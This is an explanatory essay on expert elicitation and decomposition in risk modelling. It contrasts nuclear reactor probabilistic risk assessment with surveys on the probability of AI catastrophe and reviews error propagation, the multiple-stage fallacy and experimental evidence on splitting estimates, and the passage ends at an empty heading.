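# Asking experts for model parameters or for the probability of catastrophe itself, in nuclear safety and in AI

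## What experts are asked for, and how a risk model uses it

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. Engineers, regulators and researchers use it when an event is too rare for its probability to be estimated from past cases alone. Severe reactor accidents have happened only a few times, and AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale that some researchers fear, so any estimate of how likely either is must rely at least partly on judgment.

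An engineer might ask an expert how often a particular pipe breaks. The answer is a component parameter, meaning one input of a risk model. A regulator can learn almost nothing about the danger of a meltdown from that number without a structural model, which is an explicit account of how events combine to produce the catastrophe, used to calculate its probability from the parameters. The engineer could instead ask for the probability of the catastrophe itself, called a top-level probability. Nuclear safety analysts have mostly asked about pipes, pumps and valves and calculated the rest, while surveys about AI have often asked about the catastrophe directly.

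An expert asked directly for the probability of catastrophe has to combine the relevant factors in their head. A structural model combines them on paper, where a critic can follow the steps. The model is not necessarily more accurate, though, because splitting a question also creates more places to make mistakes.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* for its staff in 2024. The guidance distinguishes direct use of expert judgment, where the answer goes straight into a decision, from indirect use, where it feeds an analysis that informs the decision. Under the recommended procedure, the organisers define the question, pick a panel with as few conflicts of interest as possible, give every expert the same data and train the panel in estimating probabilities.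 The experts then challenge one another in workshops while peer reviewers follow the whole process. The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, and the experts need not agree. NRC staff acknowledge that elicitation gathers and weighs existing knowledge but doesn't create any, and that collecting data is better where possible.

### How engineers build a reactor model

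Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates accident frequencies from fault trees, event trees, data and expert judgment. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reduces it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

The analyst starts from an initiating event, a disturbance that could start an accident, such as a pipe break or an earthquake. The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that branches on whether each safeguard in turn succeeds or fails. For example, one branch might be whether the emergency cooling works, and the next, if it doesn't, whether the containment building holds. Each path through the tree represents either a possible accident or a way one is averted.

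The event tree needs a probability at every branching, but nobody has a ready-made one for a whole cooling system, so the analyst draws a second diagram for each system. This diagram, called a fault tree, works back from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The NRC's glossary entry *Top event* defines each system named along the top of the event tree as the starting point of a fault tree. The analyst then works down until reaching components or operator actions for which failure data exist, according to the NRC's entry *Fault tree*.

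Each initiating event has a frequency, which is its average number of occurrences per year, and each safeguard has a probability of failing when called on. As Siu and colleagues point out, a frequency of 0.05 per year means that the time between events averages twenty years, not that the event occurs regularly every twenty years. Multiplying a frequency by a probability gives another frequency, so the calculation can repeat this step at each branch along the tree.

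### A small example

This example uses an invented reactor and illustrative numbers. A pipe breaks, which experts estimate happens once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The plant has two cooling trains, each a separate line of pumps, valves and power supply, and either can cool the core alone. Each train fails with probability 0.01. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

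But the trains also share a weakness. A common cause is one condition that makes several components fail together: a flood in the room that houses both pumps, say, or the same maintenance mistake on each. Suppose that a common cause disables both trains with probability 0.001. Cooling then fails if the common cause strikes or if the trains fail separately:

1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

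The core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the reactor core. Here it is 0.001 × 0.0011, or about 1.1 in a million. If the containment then fails with probability 0.1, the frequency of a radioactive release is about 1.1 in ten million per reactor-year. Multiplying the core damage frequency by the reactor-years of operation gives a top-level probability, so a hundred such reactors running for ten years would have roughly a 0.1% chance of core damage by this route.

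This is only one accident sequence, and a real PRA adds up the frequencies of thousands. Siu and colleagues put recent estimates of the total for US plants between about 4 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

In the invented plant, the common cause accounts for about ten elevenths of the probability that cooling fails. An analyst who forgot it would get 0.0001 instead of 0.0011, and so understate the probability of core damage by a factor of eleven, even if every other number were correct. The first full reactor PRA, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, showed that common-cause failures mattered to risk.

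### Where the numbers come from

The probability that a train fails comes from records. American plants have many similar pumps, valves and generators, and they track how these perform. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* pools such data, most recently through 2020. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) evaluated the unreliability of emergency power at 93 US reactors, using current plant models and updated parameters. The common-cause figure can also come from records, but there is less data for it because joint failures are rarer than single ones.

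The containment figure comes from engineering analysis, which uses physical models of what happens inside the building after the core is damaged. Engineering analysis also determines part of the risk model's structure. The two trains sit under an AND gate because calculations of heat and water flow showed that one train is enough to cool the core. If those calculations were wrong and the core needed both trains, the gate would have to be an OR gate, cooling would fail with a probability of about 0.021, and core damage would be nineteen times as frequent.

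Some initiating events are common enough to estimate from operating records, while others are too rare. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) counts 32 losses of offsite power in 1,103 reactor-years, or about 0.029 per reactor-year, so an expert has little to add. It counts only two very small loss-of-coolant accidents in 2,635 reactor-years. The estimated frequency is about 0.00095 per reactor-year, slightly above the plain ratio because the standard method for sparse counts adds half an event. The invented pipe break, at 1 in 1,000, is about as rare as this, and the records start to be too sparse at that frequency. A break a hundred times rarer would most likely not appear at all in the whole US record since 1988, which covers some 3,125 reactor-years.

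Johnson and Ma track sixteen groups of events, but larger breaks are not among them. The NRC's plant models still need frequencies for these breaks. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, by Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, lists small, medium and large losses of coolant among the initiating events. Experts fill this kind of gap. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, describe expert opinion as a source of probabilistic inputs where other sources are unavailable or not cost-effective. The NRC's *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*, which covered six reactors, likewise reserved expert judgment for issues that trees, statistics and computer simulation could not resolve.

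The table shows how the answer changes when each number in the example is wrong by a factor of ten, first too low and then too high. The original answer was 1.1 releases per ten million reactor-years.

| Input | Value | Source in the example | Releases per ten million reactor-years if the true value is ten times higher | If it is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of pipe break | 0.001 per reactor-year | Experts | 11 | 0.11 |
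| Failure of each train | 0.01 | Records | 11 | 1.0 |
| Common cause | 0.001 | Records, thinner | 10 | 0.20 |
| Containment failure | 0.1 | Engineering analysis | 11 | 0.11 |

An error in the expert's estimate carries through to the model's results, and nothing else in the tree reduces it, however good the data on pumps may be. If pipes really break once in 100 reactor-years, core damage has a frequency of 1.1 in 100,000 and a release 1.1 in a million. But the guess sits in one labelled place in the model, so an analyst can replace it when records accumulate. Siu and colleagues note that this has happened. Early PRAs took initiating event frequencies from expert judgment, and these turned out to be higher than later statistical estimates.

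A risk model uses an expert's uncertainty as well as the best guess. Suppose the panel's median is 1 in 1,000 but its 90% range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the estimates follow a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 2.7 in 1,000, because the high values pull the average up. Core damage then has a mean frequency of 2.9 in a million instead of 1.1. Siu and colleagues work through a curve of the same shape. NRC staff initially compare the mean with their numerical guidelines, so a panel that reports more uncertainty about pipes raises the calculated risk even if its median stays the same.

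### Between the pipe and the catastrophe

The two questions at the start are the ends of a range. For the invented reactor, one could ask an expert how often a pump fails to start, how likely the whole cooling system is to fail after a break, or how likely core damage is in a given year. The higher a question is in the tree, the more the expert has to combine probabilities mentally instead of on paper.

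Top-level probabilities conditional on a measurable event fall partway along this range. In standard nuclear practice, NRC staff respond to an incident at a plant by calculating the probability that core damage would follow, given what happened. Siu and colleagues describe how this figure helps to decide what size of inspection team to send. In the example, the probability of core damage given a pipe break is 0.0011. This calculation doesn't use the experts' estimate of how often pipe breaks occur, because the break has already happened.

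The same device works for a question put directly to a person. A forecaster might estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if a system passes some specified test by 2030, and the chance if none does. With a probability for the test result, the two answers combine into an overall figure:

P(catastrophe) = P(pass) × P(catastrophe, given a pass) + P(no pass) × P(catastrophe, given no pass)

This is in effect an event tree with a single branch point. Nearly all the causal reasoning stays in the forecaster's head, but one of the terms refers to something observable. Experts can also estimate a component parameter conditionally. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an elicitation in which cybersecurity experts looked at tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be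 to complete one step of an attack.

Experts may supply the structure of a model as well as its inputs. NRC staff treat this as a harder job. When a panel has to develop a model of a complex physical phenomenon, or weigh several rival models, they refer the organisers to separate, more detailed guidelines that came out of work on earthquake hazard. Experts then judge which variables to include and how they are linked, as well as what the numbers should be. A critic can still inspect the calculation, but it no longer ties the experts' opinions to anything else. This is often true of models of AI misuse.

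### What a model needs before it deserves the word "validated"

Validation means checking a model against something outside it, such as operating records, experiments or an independent analysis. A structural model can be called validated if it has a justified structure, data for most of its inputs, and some outside check. A model of AI catastrophe has to meet the same conditions before its output can be as authoritative as that of a reactor PRA.

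A structure is justified when there are reasons beyond the modeller's taste for drawing the tree one way and not another. A reactor's fault trees follow its pipes, cables and control logic, and plant staff who are not risk specialists can read a scenario and recognise it. For AI, drawing a tree is easier than justifying its structure. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree, with AND and OR gates, for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, but no blueprint determines where those gates belong. Touzet and colleagues also note that developers have no first-principles blueprint of an AI system's internal logic, because training fits that logic to data.

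Part of the justification is completeness, meaning how fully a model covers the routes to the catastrophe. No model includes them all. Analysts concentrated for years on reactors at full power, until a French study in 1990 showed that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as frequent during low-power and shutdown operation. A modeller can add a "leak" term for the routes left out, but must judge how large to make it.

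Nuclear power has data for most inputs because analysts can pool the records of similar components. Pooling assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning alike enough for the history of one to inform the future of another. Siu and colleagues argue that this assumption holds approximately for components but fails for whole plants, which differ in design, site and operation and have changed over the decades. Breaking a plant down into pumps and valves therefore gives the analyst fairer comparisons, and many more failures to study than there are plant accidents. Splitting an AI scenario into steps helps in this way only if somebody has records of the steps, and Touzet and colleagues find that historical data on AI risk are lacking.

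The outside check is the hardest to satisfy, even for reactors. Siu and colleagues concede that the accidents in a PRA are too rare for accident statistics to validate it. The NRC instead bases its confidence on the data and research behind the PRA's parts, on reviews of the models, and on outside programmes, such as inspections and studies of near-accidents, that have exposed faults in the models. Touzet and colleagues report that the US Navy's submarine safety programme does not certify a vessel based on a PRA, because it holds that nobody can verify one, and requires measurements and test results instead. The NRC can accept the weaker standard partly because it never makes a PRA result the sole basis for a decision.

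## When splitting a question into parts reduces error, in theory

Splitting a question can reduce error because the parts may be easier to judge than the whole, and because mistakes on the parts may partly cancel. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) analysed how random mistakes combine. They used a measurement model from psychology that treats each stated probability as the expert's underlying opinion plus a random error, so the same person may give different answers on different days. Their formula gives the random error of the recombined answer from the properties of the judgments about the parts, and they compared this error with that of a direct judgment.

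In an invented example, a traveller estimates the probability that a flight will be late by considering rain separately. The traveller judges that there is a 0.5 chance of rain, a 0.6 chance of delay if it rains, and a 0.2 chance of delay if it doesn't. The answer is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4. If each of the three judgments has an independent random error of about 0.1, the answer has an error of about 0.08. Splitting is therefore more accurate than a direct judgment with an error of 0.1, even though no part was easier to judge than the whole, because the calculation averages the two delay probabilities and their errors partly cancel. The gain would disappear if the chance of rain were 0.9, because nearly all the weight would fall on one of the delay probabilities. It would also disappear if rain mattered much more, say a 0.9 chance of delay with rain and 0.1 without, because an error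 in the chance of rain would then change the answer much more.

Andradóttir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, then studied how many such conditions a forecaster should use. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, found in the laboratory that this kind of splitting improved estimates. But averaging reduces only random error. If a traveller habitually underestimates delays, the estimates for both kinds of weather will be too low, and so will their average.

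### Errors in a product

Risk models multiply more than they average, and multiplication is less forgiving. Suppose a model multiplies n component parameters, and each estimate is off by some factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-error of the answer is the sum of the log-errors of the inputs:

error of product = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Let each e have a typical size (standard deviation) of s. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to n × s², so the typical error of the product is s√n. If the errors all move together, every e is the same, so the typical error is ns.

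If four quantities are multiplied together, each uncertain by a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of 4 (2 raised to the power √4). If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is uncertain by a factor of 16 (2⁴). For an expert who could have judged the product directly to within a factor of 10, splitting the question therefore reduces the error when the errors are independent and increases it when they are perfectly correlated.

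Most real cases lie in between. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the error of the product is s√(n + n(n − 1)r). The table applies this to four factors.

| Uncertainty of each factor | Product, independent errors | Product, correlation 0.5 | Product, errors moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.9 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 32 | 81 |

With factors uncertain by 2, splitting loses its advantage over the direct judgment once the correlation passes about 0.59. With factors uncertain by 3, it has almost no advantage to begin with. (The calculation suits small probabilities and frequencies. A probability of 0.8 can't be too low by a factor of 2.)

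Errors are correlated when they share a cause, such as one expert who is pessimistic about everything or a panel that has read the same misleading briefing. The inputs for the hypothetical reactor in the previous section came from different sources, which gave some protection against this. A model that takes every input from one panel has much less protection.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and overstate the uncertainty, by multiplying all the low ends of the ranges together and then all the high ends. This assumes that the errors move together. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, warn against it, since several outliers coincide less often than any one of them occurs. They also describe two groups of scientists who estimated the risk of a pandemic from influenza research that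 makes viruses more dangerous. Both groups split the question into the same simple chain, running from a laboratory infection through a failure of biosecurity, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Experts may know no more about one step of a chain than about the whole, even though the question is narrower.

### Long chains and the multiple-stage fallacy

Bias is worse than random error in a chain of estimates because it doesn't cancel. Suppose an argument has six steps, each with a true conditional probability of 0.9, and an expert puts each one 20% too low, at 0.72, which doesn't look unreasonable for any single step. The true probability that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or 53%, but the expert gets 0.72⁶, or 14%, which is about 26% of the true value.

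Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and reasoning, based a general objection on this in 2016 and called it the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, for a total of at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets implied about 75%.

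Yudkowsky first argues that people multiply the wrong probabilities. Each stage needs a probability conditional on all the earlier ones having happened, and it is hard to imagine how much one's opinion would change if they did. In an invented version of the forecast, there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with probability 0.4. At the start, the probability of passing any given stage is 0.5, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%. After four successes the candidate is probably a strong one, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 72%, close to the markets' estimate for Trump. The candidate's strength affects every stage, as the common cause affected both cooling trains.

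The second charge is that people forget alternative routes to the outcome, so a listed stage may not be necessary. The third is that they prefer middling probabilities. Six stages give an overall 50% only if they average about 89% each, and six estimates that high sound overconfident. Someone who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more stages. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares tried this in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a critique of a six-premise argument about AI. Soares's quick estimates came to 77% with three stages and 69% with six.

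Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. Jeff Kaufman, whose staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work had been singled out for criticism, disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and he saw only one plausible route to revival. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But businesses routinely estimate how many customers will get through each step of a sale, and according to Kaufman this works much better than guessing the final rate. In a comment quoted below Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, also recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

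Neither side has much evidence here. Silver's forecast is a single case, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, acknowledges that a low probability may have been reasonable in advance. The sales example works largely because a business can count customers at every step, much as reactor operators count pump failures, so it is weaker evidence about chains for which nobody has counts.

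Joe Carlsmith, replying to Soares in the same exchange, argued that the number of steps should depend on the subject. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires several unlikely events, and a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. When one factor affects several steps, Carlsmith would make it a separate premise, like the candidate's strength in the example above. This is the better answer to the objection, because it corrects the error that the Trump case revealed and keeps the multiplication. Fault trees are an awkward way to represent such shared factors. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that attach a table of conditional probabilities to each event, though someone still has to supply those probabilities.

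Lists of alternatives have the opposite bias to chains of necessary steps, so shortening a chain doesn't remove the problem. Soares points out that middling probabilities on n necessary steps push the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, while middling probabilities on n alternative routes push it towards certainty. With six independent items at 50% each, the chain gives 1 in 64 and the alternatives give 63 in 64. An analyst who describes catastrophe as a chain of necessary steps will tend to find it unlikely, and one who describes survival that way will tend to find catastrophe likely. Trying both descriptions is an easy way to check either one.

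### When averages do not multiply

Even unbiased inputs can give a biased answer if an analyst replaces each with its average too early. The mean of a product is

mean(XY) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + covariance(X, Y)

and the last term, which measures how far X and Y vary together, is zero only if they are uncorrelated. In a reactor they often aren't, because two pumps of the same model share one estimated failure probability. If that estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for the other.

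Suppose the analyst thinks the two cooling trains have the same failure probability, which is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018. The mean is still 0.01 for each train. The chance that both fail separately is either 0.000004 or 0.000324, which averages 0.000164, while squaring the mean gives 0.0001. With a lognormal curve that has the same mean and a 90% range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, the average is about 0.0007. This raises the probability that cooling fails, including the common cause, from 0.0011 to about 0.0017.

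Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Unlike in a common-cause failure, the pumps may fail independently, and only the analyst's ignorance about them is shared. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) explains that ignoring this correlation understates both the mean result and the uncertainty around it. In practice, the effect on total core damage frequency has usually been very small, because many unrelated accidents contribute to the total and data from the individual plant replace some of the shared estimates. Neither reason applies to a short model whose few inputs all come from one panel.

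Medians cause a related problem when an analyst adds up the frequencies of accident sequences. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, pointed out that analysts usually reported medians and that it is wrong to add these to get a total. Suppose ten sequences each have a median frequency of one in a million and the same tenfold range as before. The medians add up to 10 in a million, but each mean is about 2.7 in a million, so the mean of the total is about 27 in a million.

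### Routes the model leaves out

The calculations so far assume that the model contains every route to the catastrophe. NRC guidance separates uncertainty about completeness from uncertainty about parameters and about the choice of model. According to a draft of the guidance, uncertainty about completeness includes both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed method for handling.

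If the model's routes have a combined probability M and the leak term for the missing routes has probability L, and the two are independent, then

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − M) × (1 − L)

which is close to M + L when both are small. The invented reactor had a core damage frequency of 1.1 in a million per reactor-year. A leak of 0.1 in a million would hardly change that, but a leak of 10 in a million would raise it to 11.1, and better data on pumps would then make almost no difference.

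Leaving the leak out, as some models of AI-enabled cyberattacks do, is the same as setting it to zero. That assumes the model includes every route, which is a strong claim given that even reactor analysts overlooked shutdown operation for years. A leak can also be too large. Kaufman's first cryonics estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that together they made failure 75% likely. Omitting an alternative route makes a model's answer too low, but omitting a necessary step makes it too high.

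Sometimes an analyst can put an upper limit on the risk a model omits without knowing its size. The NRC guidance allows for bounding analyses, which aim to show that an omitted contributor would add little even on pessimistic assumptions. This works for a hazard that analysts have identified but left out, such as a rare type of storm. For hazards that nobody has thought of, the NRC relies on monitoring plants and correcting problems as they appear, which is possible only if the first problems are survivable.

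### If the argument itself is wrong

A model may include every route and still have a gate of the wrong kind, a mistaken theory behind it or a slip in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

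where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model puts the catastrophe at one in a million. An analyst is 99% confident that the model is sound, and thinks that the catastrophe would have a probability of 1 in 100 if it weren't. The sum is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's own figure. About 99% of this comes from the second term. If better data cut the model's figure to one in a billion, the answer would still be about 1 in 10,000.

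Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that arguments that look sound fail more often than one time in a million. One analysis estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

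Their main case is particle physics. A safety study for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk of a disaster that would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the study's upper limit on the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of an even smaller probability, below 10⁻⁴⁰, for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. No argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence in its conclusion.

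The Brookhaven study was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, when observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year. So a flawed argument may have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) may be very small. Ord and colleagues regard P(X | not A) as the hardest number in the formula to estimate, yet in the example above it matters as much as the chance that the model is wrong.

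Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an error in a model could as easily mean the risk is lower as higher, but they argue that when a model's estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. This argument is weaker for higher estimates. If a model gives a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe, doubts about the model might move the estimate in either direction, and they can raise it at most tenfold.

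A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. Suppose either argument, if sound, implies a risk of one in a million. With P(X | not A) still at 1 in 100, the estimated risk falls from about 100 in a million to 2 in a million. Operating experience can reduce the other factor, P(X | not A). If the true core damage frequency were 1 in 100 per reactor-year, the roughly 3,000 reactor-years of US operation since 1988 would have produced about thirty damaged cores, so an analyst who doubts a reactor model still has grounds for rejecting a figure that high.

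An expert who states the probability of catastrophe directly can still have this problem, because the expert also reasons from some picture of how the catastrophe would happen, and that picture can be wrong. The answer is supposed to be P(X) itself, with every doubt already included, but some experts will have allowed for a mistaken picture and others won't, and a critic can't tell which from a single number. With a written model, the critic can at least ask how likely each step is to be mistaken and add the second term.

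That second term is itself a direct judgment, because once the model has failed there is nothing left to calculate from. Splitting the question therefore never fully removes direct judgment of the catastrophe, and the weight of that judgment depends on how far one can trust the model. At 99% confidence in the model, the analyst's 1 in 100 has a weight of 0.01. For a model that nobody has been able to check, 50% confidence might be more honest, and the answer would then be about 1 in 200, or half the direct judgment, whatever the model's result.

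## Experiments comparing judgments made in parts with judgments made whole

In theory, splitting a question helps if people judge the parts better than the whole and don't make the same mistake on every part. Psychologists have tested whether people meet these conditions, mostly with questions whose answers are in an almanac, so that they could check both methods against the truth. They usually measure accuracy with an error factor, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. If the true value is 100, estimates of 20 and 500 both have an error factor of 5, and a perfect estimate has an error factor of 1.

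### Estimating large numbers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities. About half estimated each quantity directly, and the rest answered questions about its parts. For example, the direct group estimated how many pounds of tobacco the US produced in 1969. The others made fourteen smaller estimates, including the share of people who smoked cigarettes, the number a smoker smoked per day, and the number of cigarettes in a pound of tobacco.

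Splitting did worse in only one of thirteen comparisons and significantly better in nine. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the split ones. The gain was largest where people knew least. Students could already estimate the number of American families to within about 40%, and splitting barely helped. At the other extreme was the number of postcards that high school students had sent in for a radio contest. There splitting cut the median error factor from 831 to 148 in one group of students and from 351 to 185 in another, which still left both answers useless. (The published paper misprinted the true number as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the figure without questioning it.)

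MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, used sixteen quantities of the same kind and also found that splitting a question into parts improved accuracy on the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, sorted the results by the size of the true number and by how much people disagreed about it. With splitting, the typical error factor fell from 99 to 3 for six large and disputed quantities, such as the number of cigarettes, but rose from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller and less disputed ones, such as the number of physicians.

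These error factors compare each group's average answer with the truth. Averaging removes most of the random differences between people, so if the average is wrong by a factor of 99, most of them erred in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people without a feel for very large numbers replace them with smaller ones that seem more reasonable. Splitting the question can therefore correct a bias that averaging cannot, provided that it replaces the unfamiliar number with familiar ones.

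MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 280 people who answered advertisements in a student newspaper in Oregon. They randomly assigned each person to the direct or the split version of the questions. The table gives the average error factors.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
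| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
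| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large numbers, though the gains for shoes and pants were small enough to be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as twentyfold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. By the same calculation, splitting made the typical error on the four small numbers about one and a half times as large.

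The worst result was for the question about Argentine immigrants. People typically misjudged one part, the US population, by a factor of about two, so most of the final error, a factor of 47, must have come from the other parts. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, so splitting had replaced one hard question with several. Among the questions with large answers, splitting failed only for the one about *TV Guide*. MacGregor and Armstrong give a similar explanation for that failure, that people estimated the parts no more accurately than the total.

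### Why agreement is a poor guide

MacGregor and Armstrong wanted a rule that an analyst could apply without knowing the answer. They recommend that the analyst consider splitting a question into parts only when people are very unsure of the answer and a trial group's highest estimates have at least seven digits. The analyst should then compare how widely answers vary under each method, and keep the direct question if its answers vary less.

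Their own data on car accidents show how this last step can go wrong. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, far below the true 24 million. The middle half of the split estimates ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million, a wider range but one that contained the truth. An analyst following the rule would have kept the direct question and got a much worse answer. (The published error factor of 1.9 for the split version doesn't fit these ranges, which imply at least 2.7, but the gain is large either way.)

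The direct group agreed more closely because its members shared a bias. Experts asked for the probability of a catastrophe may also agree because they share a bias, but their answers can't be checked against an almanac.

In his 2001 review of the field, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor kept the main condition that a question should be split only if people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. He recommended splitting mostly for very uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in unfamiliar units, and he too warned about correlated errors. He also suggested splitting the same question in several ways and reconciling the answers. This seems the most useful advice for a risk modeller, because a large difference between the results of two trees reveals a problem that the modeller would miss with only one.

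### Ranges and probabilities

The evidence for splitting a question into parts is weaker when people have to state their uncertainty as well as a best guess. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993), in *The Use of Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables*, studied probability distributions instead of single numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong report that splitting was more accurate in that study for three quantities of at least eight digits, including a drugstore chain's annual sales in Hawaii.

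Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, found that estimating in parts brought little or no gain in accuracy or in calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. They told participants the US population, which had caused trouble in the Oregon experiment. Participants reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, so finding the parts easier doesn't guarantee a better answer.

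Arithmetic gives a reason to expect that splitting a judgment into parts will improve ranges less than best guesses. If people state ranges for the parts that are half as wide as their errors warrant, the range for the product will also be half as wide as it should be, however many parts there are and even if the errors are independent.

The Oregon participants also stated how likely their answers were to fall within 10% of the truth. When answering directly, they expected this 38.9% of the time and achieved it 10.9% of the time. With the split questions, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. Overconfidence fell slightly, but only because people became less confident, as they were no more likely to come within 10%. Splitting did prevent some enormous errors on large numbers.

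The best result for the probabilities of events comes from the study by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, which used the averaging kind of split, as in the flight-delay example. In two experiments on 32 general knowledge questions, graduate business students gave more consistent answers this way when they repeated the questionnaire. Their probabilities also scored better on a rule that penalises the squared distance from the truth. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* attributes the gain to smaller random errors and to fewer probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Avoiding extreme probabilities helps in a quiz, where people are usually overconfident, but it could do harm when the true probability is one in a million. These experiments can't show whether it would.

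Forecasting experiments have mostly tested other kinds of splitting. Edmundson (1990) found that people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part separately. That task offers plenty of past data on each component, so the result is weak evidence about a forecaster who multiplies six conditional probabilities to predict a single event. There is therefore little experimental evidence on the multiple-stage fallacy. Goodwin and Wright (1993) cautioned that splitting may reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering many questions tires people.

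### Who chooses the parts

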